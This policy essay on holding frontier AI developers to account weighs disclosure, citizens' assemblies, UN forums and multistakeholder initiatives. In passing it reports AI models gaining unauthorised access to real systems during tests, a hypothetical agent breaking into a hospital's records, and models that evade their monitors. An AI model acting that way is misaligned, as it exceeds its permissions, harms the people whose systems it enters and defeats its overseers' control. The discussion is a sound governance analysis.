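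Preparing an account can also reveal things that whoever is preparing it didn't know. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and disclosed three in July. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a batch that the search had missed and found a fourth case there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company found the fourth case because it was preparing to show its records to someone else, although no one had threatened it with a penalty for missing the case.

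Once reasons are public, critics can quote them back at whoever gave them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who compared the November assessment with Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This charge was much harder to dismiss than a complaint that Anthropic was moving too fast, because Anthropic had chosen the threshold.

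Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a longer exchange, in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its talk of caution. One was a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, telling Congress that a misconfiguration explained its models' attacks better than misaligned goals did. Amodei replied publicly and at length. He conceded that the company could have handled three of the nine better, including the letter, and defended the rest as ordinary business or necessary flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. Calvin had no power to demand a response, but Amodei presumably thought that silence would look worse.

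A company can protect itself from such treatment by giving vaguer reasons. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are already too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. A company can also change the standard, as Anthropic did when it loosened its safety policy. It then has to defend the change, but that may be easier than keeping its original promise.

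People who write safety cases usually know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed all along that the Nimrod was safe, so they treated the work largely as paperwork. Anthropic's staff could do the same, even if they are sincere. But reviewers can test an argument without knowing the motives behind it. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's case on misalignment but rejected most of the argument for it, and the numbered claims made it easier to see where the two disagreed.

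Secrecy is a harder problem, because reviewers can show the public what is wrong with an argument only if they can show the evidence. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists don't have to trust an evaluator's judgement and can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Competitors could also learn from the published evidence which safety methods work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check but argued that the withheld details would show other laboratories how to speed up.

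McCandlish's argument is plausible for research on acceleration, where the same document may both show the danger and explain how to go faster, but it is weaker for monitoring failures. Redactions also need not matter much. METR reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that nothing important to its conclusions was withheld, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena evidence that really is too dangerous to publish. American legislators could then judge Anthropic's reasons for themselves, but a parliament in another country could not.

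Even if disclosure were complete, most people couldn't follow it. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that people accept power more readily when they can understand the reasons for decisions and challenge them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) therefore recommends stable, published principles for what a system will and won't do, short plain-language letters explaining decisions with serious consequences, and an impartial review for anyone who objects.

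Journalists and specialists can put the longer documents into plain language, much as analysts read company accounts for investors, but they leave out details in doing so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the summary that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That summary is easy to understand, but it omits that METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

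Abiri's larger reservation is about authority. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks these opinions can make Meta's moderation more acceptable but cannot explain why Meta should have so much power over speech. Someone in another country could likewise find nothing wrong with a developer's risk report and still ask who authorised the company to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

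## The case for assemblies of randomly chosen citizens

Governments could ask a random sample of the public how much risk from AI people should bear, rather than let a company decide for them. A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lottery to mirror a population, that learns about a question, deliberates and makes recommendations. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known kind. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to ancient Athens and its revival to the 2010s, with Ireland's assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage among the famous examples.

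### How forty people in Switzerland drafted proposals on AI

In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland together with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it worked.

The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and people there received a letter inviting them to fill in a short survey about AI and say whether they could give up two weekends. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing to come. These volunteers were not quite typical even of the respondents. About 49 per cent had a university-level education, against 44 per cent of all respondents, and 7 per cent placed themselves well to the right in politics, against 11 per cent.

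A stratified lottery is meant to correct such imbalances. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political leaning, then adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the final group of 40 would come close to them. Fifteen of the 40 had a university-level education. About 87 of the volunteers had one and 90 did not, so the chance of selection was roughly 17 per cent for the first group and 28 per cent for the second. But a lottery can correct only for characteristics that have targets. The survey also asked how people felt about AI, but the listed targets do not include this, so the assembly may have been keener on AI than the region's population, or more worried about it.

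On the first day the members agreed on rules for their discussions, such as a fair share of speaking time. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL centre, then explained how AI works, and two members of parliament from different parties talked about regulation. More experts took questions the next morning. A briefing should ideally include people who disagree, so that members hear the best case for each side. None of the speakers EPFL names are from a frontier developer.

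Members did most of the work in small groups, with facilitators to stop confident members from doing all the talking. By the end of the first weekend they had identified eight clusters of issues, which they cut to five on the third day. Five groups then took one each. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them as a full assembly, voted on which to keep, and corrected the wording on a large screen.

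The members made 20 proposals by the organisers' count, some for politicians and some for society at large. They wanted a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether AI meets standards of good practice. They also suggested audits and further citizens' assemblies to assess how well the national AI strategy was being carried out, so they apparently thought that people like themselves could both give advice and judge results.

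### What a lottery could add between states

The 2026 texts on AI don't make anyone responsible for deciding whether a signatory has broken its promise. Independent evaluators work on terms that developers set, and national institutes belong to governments. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens would belong to neither developers nor governments, and its members couldn't stand for re-election. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes such assemblies, argues in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that this frees members from campaign finance and the lobbying that comes with it.

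A lottery also offers a way round the difficulty that Grant and Keohane found in holding power to account on behalf of everyone it affects. It can give each of the world's eight billion people the same tiny chance of a seat, even though they cannot all attend a meeting. If a world assembly of 100 followed population, India would have about 18 members, China 17 and the United States 4. People from outside China and the United States, which have most of the frontier developers, would hold nearly four-fifths of the seats. They could help set the standards for a technology over which they now have almost no say.

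The assembly could not fine anyone, so its influence would depend on others publicizing its conclusions. A government can dismiss criticism from a rival state as self-interest and criticism from a campaign group as activism. It would find it harder to dismiss the conclusions of a hundred randomly chosen citizens who had spent weeks on the evidence.

### Proposals for AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) recommended assemblies for AI. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang applied the idea to the pace of frontier development. They want a citizens' assembly to serve as a witness alongside the evaluators. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

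However, such an assembly would know only what evaluators and inspectors told it. If the Chinese government distrusts an American evaluator's finding, the agreement of a hundred lay people may not reassure it. The assembly would be more useful for deciding what to make of undisputed findings, such as whether a model that evades its monitors once in a thousand attempts is safe enough to release. It would also be hard to guarantee that members are independent of their governments, since those from authoritarian countries could face reprisals when they return home.

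Because a full assembly might take years, Landemore had set out a faster, three-stage plan in August in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. Smaller numbers of people would then debate and correct the draft online, in real time. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly. The United Nations would convene this assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

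Landemore compares the result of such an assembly to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke against those who violate it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for chips. But other governments would have to impose these penalties, and they would be tempted to make exceptions, as with any sanction.

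Connected by Data, a British non-profit, had taken a more practical approach in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compared five options:

- Citizens could review the AI summits and the scientific reports that governments commission for them.
- An independent global assembly could deliberate on AI and choose its own agenda.
- Communities around the world could hold their own discussions on common questions and pool the results.
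- Online tools could collect and sort the views of very large numbers of people.
- Organisers of deliberations on other subjects, such as climate, could add questions about AI.

The first option comes closest to accountability, because citizens would examine what governments had done. It has also been tried on a small scale. During the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, a People's Panel on AI spent four days following the summit and its fringe events, questioned experts who had taken part, and wrote recommendations. The independent assembly would have the most freedom but no guaranteed audience. The other three could reach far more people, though a pooled set of local discussions probably could not cross-examine a company.

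The Citizens' Track, a campaign for public participation in AI governance, tries to connect public deliberation on AI to official talks. It published a white paper in July 2026, as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. According to Davies's summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign asks leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where governments have to make room for evidence from public deliberation. The accompanying case book covers more than 80 public processes on AI, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

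Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives examples of possible docking points. Citizens could contribute to the agenda before a meeting and have a slot in the main programme. Affected communities could take part in any review of whether governments had kept their commitments, and a permanent body could track what became of the public's suggestions. The review would matter most for accountability, but it could happen only if the Dialogue had commitments to review.

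Two proposals for assemblies within countries would let citizens make a decision themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests an American council of 100 people who would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions, the written principles that guide a model's behaviour, from a pool of candidates. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies" that would decide, on behalf of the people affected, whether a company may train AI on their data and on what conditions. A national law could make either decision binding, but no law can do that for a world assembly.

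### Why somebody has to answer

The Swiss organisers describe their 20 proposals as a "working basis" to inform academic, institutional and political reflection. A minister can ignore them without breaking a promise or owing anyone an explanation, so even good proposals cannot be used to hold anyone to account.

A duty to respond obliges a decision-maker to accept, amend or reject each recommendation and say why. Barcelona has such a rule for its participation platform, Decidim, where any resident can make proposals without being chosen by lottery. Gardels explains in *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving* that officials must give a reasoned answer to the recommendations, and that the platform then reports whether the city carries out its decisions.

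The parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has to consider how to enact the recommendations of a citizens' assembly of about 30 people. Gardels credits the process with a ban on mobile phones in middle schools and with money to recruit young people into nursing. After the assembly ends, a separate council of former assembly members follows up on what the parliament does.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows what can happen when a promise to respond is loose. President Emmanuel Macron told its 150 members that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. They made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers then weakened many of the others. The members met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. They were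 holding the government to account by publicly judging its record against what it had promised. The mark was embarrassing, but the climate law that parliament passed that summer still fell well short of what the members had asked for.

A frontier developer could take on the same duty through a voluntary commitment. If the Paris Declaration had required each signatory to answer an assembly's recommendations in writing within 60 days, anyone could have seen on day 61 which companies had not replied. It is harder to tell whether a company has "supported" evaluation "where appropriate". A company could still reject every recommendation with a stock phrase, as many British firms did under comply or explain, so the assembly's members would need the right to question the replies, preferably at a meeting the company had agreed to attend.

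### Does a small group bypass everyone else?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that giving assemblies power over policy would be a mistake even if their members were perfectly selected. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont starts from the idea that people govern themselves only if they can see their laws as ones they could reasonably endorse. That requires public debate, in which they can hear the reasons for a law and object to them. Lafont considers letting an assembly decide a shortcut, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to the few who deliberated.

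Lafont argues that a fair sample of citizens won't necessarily decide as the public would have, because its members resemble the public only until they start learning. Deliberation is supposed to change their minds, and the more it does so, the less they speak for people who haven't been through it. The Swiss members had a significantly more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. A neighbour who was still worried would have no particular reason to accept their judgement, and could not know whether four days of briefings would have changed her mind too.

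Chance makes this worse in a small group. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would favour a ban after full deliberation. A simple random sample of 40 people would still have about a 7 per cent chance of containing a majority opposed to it. With 100 people, the chance is under 2 per cent. A larger assembly, or several held in parallel, would reduce this risk but not answer Lafont's main point.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a similar concern about research on AI and democracy, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour instead of assemblies that meet for a limited time. A developer can outlast an assembly that disbands after four days more easily than it can outlast a trade union or a patients' association.

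Defenders of assemblies point out that citizens already defer to ministers and experts whose reasoning they haven't followed. Lafont can reply that voters can at least remove a minister. But a nurse in Kenya can't vote out the American officials or company directors who decide how fast frontier AI develops. An assembly would replace decisions she has no control over, so the loss that concerns Lafont would be much smaller for her.

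An assembly can also start a debate rather than settle it. In Ireland, an assembly recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in the 2018 referendum. No referendum can settle the pace of AI worldwide, but governments could hold national ones, as Landemore suggests. Lafont welcomes this kind of use, including mini-publics that contest official policy or alert the public to something it has overlooked. The objection is therefore strong against an assembly that decides how fast AI may advance, but fairly weak against one that questions developers and publishes what it thinks of their answers.

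### Who runs it, and whom it answers to

Whoever pays for an assembly, words its question and picks its experts can influence the result without telling anybody how to vote. The Swiss members recommended lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL and Apertus, an open AI model that EPFL helped to build, as examples of where it could go. EPFL had organised the assembly and paid for part of it, and Salathé, the main expert, was one of the organisers. The members may well have favoured research funding anyway, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, though people cannot always tell when someone has steered them.

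The problem would be more serious if AI companies ran the first stage of a global process, as Landemore proposes. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that one speaker asked whether a process commissioned by the organisations it is meant to govern can be real oversight, or is only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. Landemore concedes that the models that would summarise everyone's answers tend to compress the world's moral diversity, and that a few laboratories control them. The later stages are meant to let people correct the draft, with the UN making sure that the companies don't end up owning it.

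Organisers can limit their own influence fairly simply by publishing the briefing papers, letting critics and supporters of a proposal each choose some of the speakers, and allowing members to call their own witnesses or change the question. Funding from several governments and foundations would make it harder for any one funder to demand a result. But money is scarce, and Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* mentions help with a fundraising plan for a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI, which suggests that the project was still some way from choosing members.

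Because assembly members don't stand for re-election, a freedom Chwalisz values, they answer to nobody for a careless or biased judgement. Juries have the same defect, so courts limit what a jury may decide and allow appeals. An assembly could similarly leave the final decision to bodies whose members can be removed, and it could publish its reasons along with any minority view. This is another reason to give it little more than the power to demand answers.

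### Can lay people judge frontier AI?

Siu (2025) acknowledges in *Let the Public Govern AI* that AI policy is often so complex and changes so quickly that ordinary people's views are hard to capture. The EPFL organisers suspected that the technical subject had put some people off answering their letter and so kept them out of the lottery.

How much this matters depends on what the assembly has to do. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials have to act at once in an emergency, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they are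 allowed to do.

Suppose an assembly decides that a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's computers should stop the training run until outside evaluators understand the cause. A few months later, an agent gets into a hospital's records. Engineers and evaluators take three weeks to work out how it happened, and find that the company restarted training after two days. The assembly's members can ask the company why it restarted without understanding the code, provided that evaluators can explain the evidence plainly and the company has agreed to attend.

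Speed is a harder problem than expertise. A standard that takes a year to agree on may be written for models that are already outdated, so a permanent assembly with rotating members would probably suit AI better than one set up from scratch each time. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a global assembly was already being set up, with climate as its first subject.

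### Local assemblies instead of a global one

Some of the strongest supporters of citizens' assemblies doubt that a global one is worth the money. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, object that there is no global public authority "with teeth" to carry out such an assembly's recommendations. They also find that global deliberations tend to produce statements too broad to put into practice, citing an earlier climate assembly's declaration as an example.

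Verhulst and Chwalisz would rather fund local and regional assemblies. A town or a hospital knows its own circumstances, and people in different places may reasonably want different things from AI in health care. Residents can watch a local decision being made and see whether it changes anything, which builds trust. Verhulst and Chwalisz add that AI systems need a social licence, the informal consent of the community that has to live with them. They argue that a community can give this consent only through repeated contact with those in charge. Most importantly, a local assembly can report to a council that has the power to act. A database kept by the GovLab, which Verhulst co-founded, lists 153 examples of local AI governance.

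The Swiss survey gives them some support. In it, 31 per cent of respondents said the Swiss government should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, while only 7 per cent chose international organisations.

But a town that can decide whether its schools use a chatbot still can't slow down a training run on another continent. If a model escapes its developer's control, the residents of a well-governed town are as exposed as anyone else. Verhulst and Chwalisz say they don't reject global governance, but want several layers of governance, with the local ones coming first. The Citizens' Track is roughly this kind of compromise, because communities would hold their own assemblies and the UN would provide somewhere to send the results.

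Their complaint that assemblies lack enforcement power is harder to answer. It applies less to an assembly that reports to particular governments and companies that have each promised beforehand to reply. Five governments signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration. These governments and companies could promise now to reply to a shared assembly, without waiting for a world authority or for the United States and China.

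## The case for forums of governments, companies and civil groups

An assembly of citizens can question a developer only if the developer agrees to attend. A multistakeholder forum tries to solve this problem by including companies from the start in a standing meeting with governments, civil groups and experts. Most experience with such forums comes from the internet and supply chains, where companies also operate across borders and no single government can supervise them.

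### Forums that talk, decide or assess

Some forums, such as the Internet Governance Forum, are only for discussion. The United Nations has convened it every year since 2006 and made it permanent in December 2025. Officials, engineers, companies and campaigners all speak there, and it is easy for them to attend because they don't negotiate a binding text. Campaigners can question company representatives, but the representatives don't have to answer.

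ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Groups representing domain-name sellers, other businesses and non-commercial users draft its policies, governments advise, and a board adopts the result. ICANN can enforce these policies because companies need a contract with it to run or sell most kinds of domain name. In 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the non-profit that manages .org addresses to an investment firm. Charities protested, California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse, and in April 2020 the board withheld its consent, which ended the sale. Nobody has similar control over AI. The few companies and governments that control access to chips and cloud computing come closest.

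Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), including Google, Meta and Microsoft, have promised to respect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. Every two or three years, an outside assessor examines each company's policies and how it handled particular demands, then reports to GNI's board, which includes companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. The board can question the company before deciding whether it is making a good-faith effort to keep the promise, and can ultimately expel it.

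That process has all four elements of accountability, though the company picks its assessor from an approved list and can withhold trade secrets. State secrecy is another problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 because surveillance orders prevented companies from telling other members what they were doing. A forum on frontier AI would probably face the same problem.

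### Why a room of states is not enough

Supporters of these forums argue that states alone cannot hold developers to account because companies have most of the information and make most of the decisions. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

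Suppose a meeting of states asks the United States why an American company's agent broke into a foreign hospital's computers. The American delegate may know only what the company reported, and may want to protect the company. If the company's engineers also attend, other delegates can ask them what the logs contain. Civil groups can keep asking when governments that buy the company's models, or hope for one of its data centres, would rather drop the matter. A developer may also be the only participant who can reveal that a government asked it to weaken a safeguard.

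A powerful government can already order a company developing advanced AI in its territory to hand over documents, but most countries have no such company. According to the UN report, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A forum could give their officials a chance to question executives they have no power to summon.

### The first UN Global Dialogue

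In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and "all relevant stakeholders" that lasts up to two days. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), describes the Dialogue as a platform to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Topics for discussion include accountability for AI systems, safety, human rights, open models, and help for countries that lack computing power and skills. The resolution excludes military AI.

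The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that six months of consultations beforehand had produced over 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister.

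Attendance figures vary widely:

- The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which describes a talk with the co-chairs, gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.
- CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 organisations.
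- EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), citing the UN's website, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

The counts may differ because some include registrations or people who followed online. By any count, few participants can have said much. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) allotted governments two hours of the opening day's plenary and a mixed session of stakeholders one. If all 163 delegations had spoken in those two hours, each would have had about 44 seconds. Two of the afternoon sessions ran at the same time, which is harder for a small charity than for a company that can send a team.

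The Dialogue also received the first report from the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The General Assembly approved the panel in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Despite the US vote, the panel includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese scientists.

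The panel concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Its mandate doesn't allow it to recommend policies. It can synthesise existing research but has no right to demand unpublished data from companies.

This leaves the panel dependent on the companies it describes. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel's report warns against developers' assessments of their own models but relies heavily on such evidence for its claims about capabilities. They also object that the report names the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts, and contains no declarations of members' interests, although the General Assembly required candidates to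 disclose any conflicts when nominated. They add that none of this is evidence of capture. The panel's independence from governments was also contentious. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries in the negotiations wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

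- AI could do a great deal for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few people would disagree with any of these points, and none of them commits anyone to a particular action.

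The resolution does not entitle the Dialogue to demand a report from a developer or to summon its executives, and governments have no duty to answer questions there either. A company can give a speech and leave, and the other participants cannot hold it to account.

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They have to hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. This will be harder than running the first meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

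Companies and civil groups can contribute to the common understandings, but only governments will agree on them. If the process eventually produces a commitment, developers may not be party to it.

### Who gets into the AI summits

The Dialogue is at least open to every country and has written rules. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host largely chooses the guests and the agenda. Before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, more than 100 civil society groups and individuals complained in an open letter that it was a closed event dominated by big technology companies. They said it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The Paris summit in February 2025 was far larger, and its organisers consulted thousands of citizens beforehand, but governments still decided what went into the final declaration.

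Executives get closer to political leaders. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the leaders of the G7, where the topics included regulation. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission that brings together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its roughly 44 members also include heads of UN agencies, but Tanner and colleagues mention no civil groups among them.

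Civil groups were not satisfied with the Dialogue either. Five coalitions assessed it in the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) from the Global Network Initiative (GNI). CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance* reports that they thought it an important step towards a global forum but complained of unequal participation. At a meeting GNI and an Indian university centre later held in Geneva, participants wanted more openness about who shapes the agenda and what happens to the contributions people submit. Civil groups can hardly use the Dialogue to hold anyone to account if they don't know why their questions were left off the agenda.

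### What happened to forty earlier initiatives

Industries such as farming, mining and clothing have used multistakeholder initiatives since the 1990s. The Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity (MSI Integrity), a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, spent a decade studying them. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international initiatives with more than 10,000 member companies. Each had a multistakeholder governing body, set standards that affected human rights, and had some way of assuring the public that members complied. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) was the only one specific to the technology industry.

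The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies. For some questions they looked at a smaller group of initiatives, such as the ten oldest and ten newest.

They found that monitoring was weak. Most initiatives did not require any unannounced audits. None of the 20 oldest and newest had rules for the full range of problems people might face in reporting abuse, such as reprisals or the lack of an interpreter. Only half of the initiatives that monitored compliance published their reports online. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled.

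Injured people had little chance of redress. Almost a third of the initiatives had no complaints procedure of their own. Of the 27 that had one, only 7 disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints, 6 offered complainants any help, and 3 required injured people's input on the remedy. Among the initiatives that disclosed who governed them, only 13 per cent gave affected people seats on the governing body, and none gave them a majority.

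MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives have failed as a way to hold companies accountable, protect people's rights or provide remedies. They could achieve something while companies were willing to change, but very little once that willingness ended. MSI Integrity still considers them useful for learning, building trust and trying out new standards, as long as governments also regulate.

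The study is more convincing about the initiatives' procedures than about their results. Only 5 of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on people in the previous five years, which means that much of the evidence needed to judge results doesn't exist. Nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved without the initiatives. Many of those companies bought from thousands of farms or factories, whereas an AI forum would have only a handful of frontier developers to monitor. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, a reply to the study, warned against dismissing these initiatives too soon.

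A newer experiment, Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), tested a related arrangement with a group of clothing brands that bought from 84 factories in Bangladesh. At a random selection of the factories, the brands enforced a legal requirement to have a safety committee of workers and managers. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no sign of lower wages or employment, though badly managed factories gained little. As customers, the brands had leverage over the factories that a charity on a governing board doesn't have. Banks, hospitals and governments that buy a developer's models could have similar leverage if they took part in an AI forum.

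No comparable experiment exists for AI. The UN's scientific panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, codes and industry alliances, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

### Capture, money and blurred responsibility

Companies can use voting rules to block a forum's decisions, even without a majority. Suppose a board has 20 members, half of them from companies, and needs a two-thirds vote to expel anyone. Expelling a company would take 14 votes, so at least four company representatives would have to vote against another company, knowing that theirs could be next. MSI Integrity found that reformers were often in this position. Competition might help a little in AI, since Anthropic and OpenAI could each gain from the other's embarrassment, but both also have reason to avoid a harsh precedent. A better rule would let companies speak and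 submit evidence but leave the verdict to the other members.

Members with more money can make more use of a forum's rules. A developer can send lawyers and engineers to every meeting, while a civil group may have one person who covers AI along with other issues. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and civil groups, in 2020 because it had not seen the forum change how the companies behaved. It had almost no other sanction than resigning. Companies could pay a levy into a fund they don't control, which civil groups could use to hire their own technical staff.

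When many parties share responsibility, it also becomes less clear who must act. A minister can say that no new law is needed because a forum is handling the issue, and a developer can say that it is waiting for the forum's standard. MSI Integrity says governments should treat the existence of such a forum as a warning that they have left a gap in the law.

Defenders of these forums can reply that the realistic alternative is often no forum. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other avenues for cooperation are shrinking fast. That is a good reason to keep the Dialogue, but it doesn't justify leaving it without any power to ask questions.

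### Turning an audience into an account-holder

MSI Integrity contrasts most of the initiatives it studied with schemes that workers design and can enforce by law. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed a well-known agreement of this kind, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found, and brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. Unions had as many seats as brands on the committee in charge.

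If a brand broke its promise, the unions could take it to arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016, and in January 2018 one of the brands agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly to make factories safer. The unions could hold brands to account because they had inspectors' reports, had a right to demand answers, and could go to arbitration if the answers were unsatisfactory.

| Forum | Who must answer | Who judges | What can follow |
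|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum | No one | No one | Publicity |
| AI summits | No one | No one | Publicity |
| UN Global Dialogue | No one | No one, though the co-chairs write a summary | Publicity, and common understandings between governments |
| ICANN | Companies that run or sell domain names | ICANN's staff and board | Loss of a contract |
| Global Network Initiative | Member companies | A board that includes companies | Expulsion |
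| Bangladesh Accord | Brands that signed | A committee of brands and unions, then arbitrators | An award that courts can enforce |

Arbitration is especially useful for promises that cross borders. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, generally enforce arbitrators' awards from other countries. A frontier developer could sign a contract with foreign hospitals and trade unions, promising to report any incident that affected them within 15 days and to answer written questions within 30. If it refused to answer, an arbitrator could find it in breach and award damages, which a court in the developer's own country could enforce. This would not require a new treaty or help from the developer's government. But the United States and China apply the convention only to commercial disputes, so lawyers would have to draft the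 contract carefully. It would also be hard to get a developer to sign, since clothing brands agreed to binding arbitration over factory safety in Bangladesh only after a building collapse killed more than 1,100 people.

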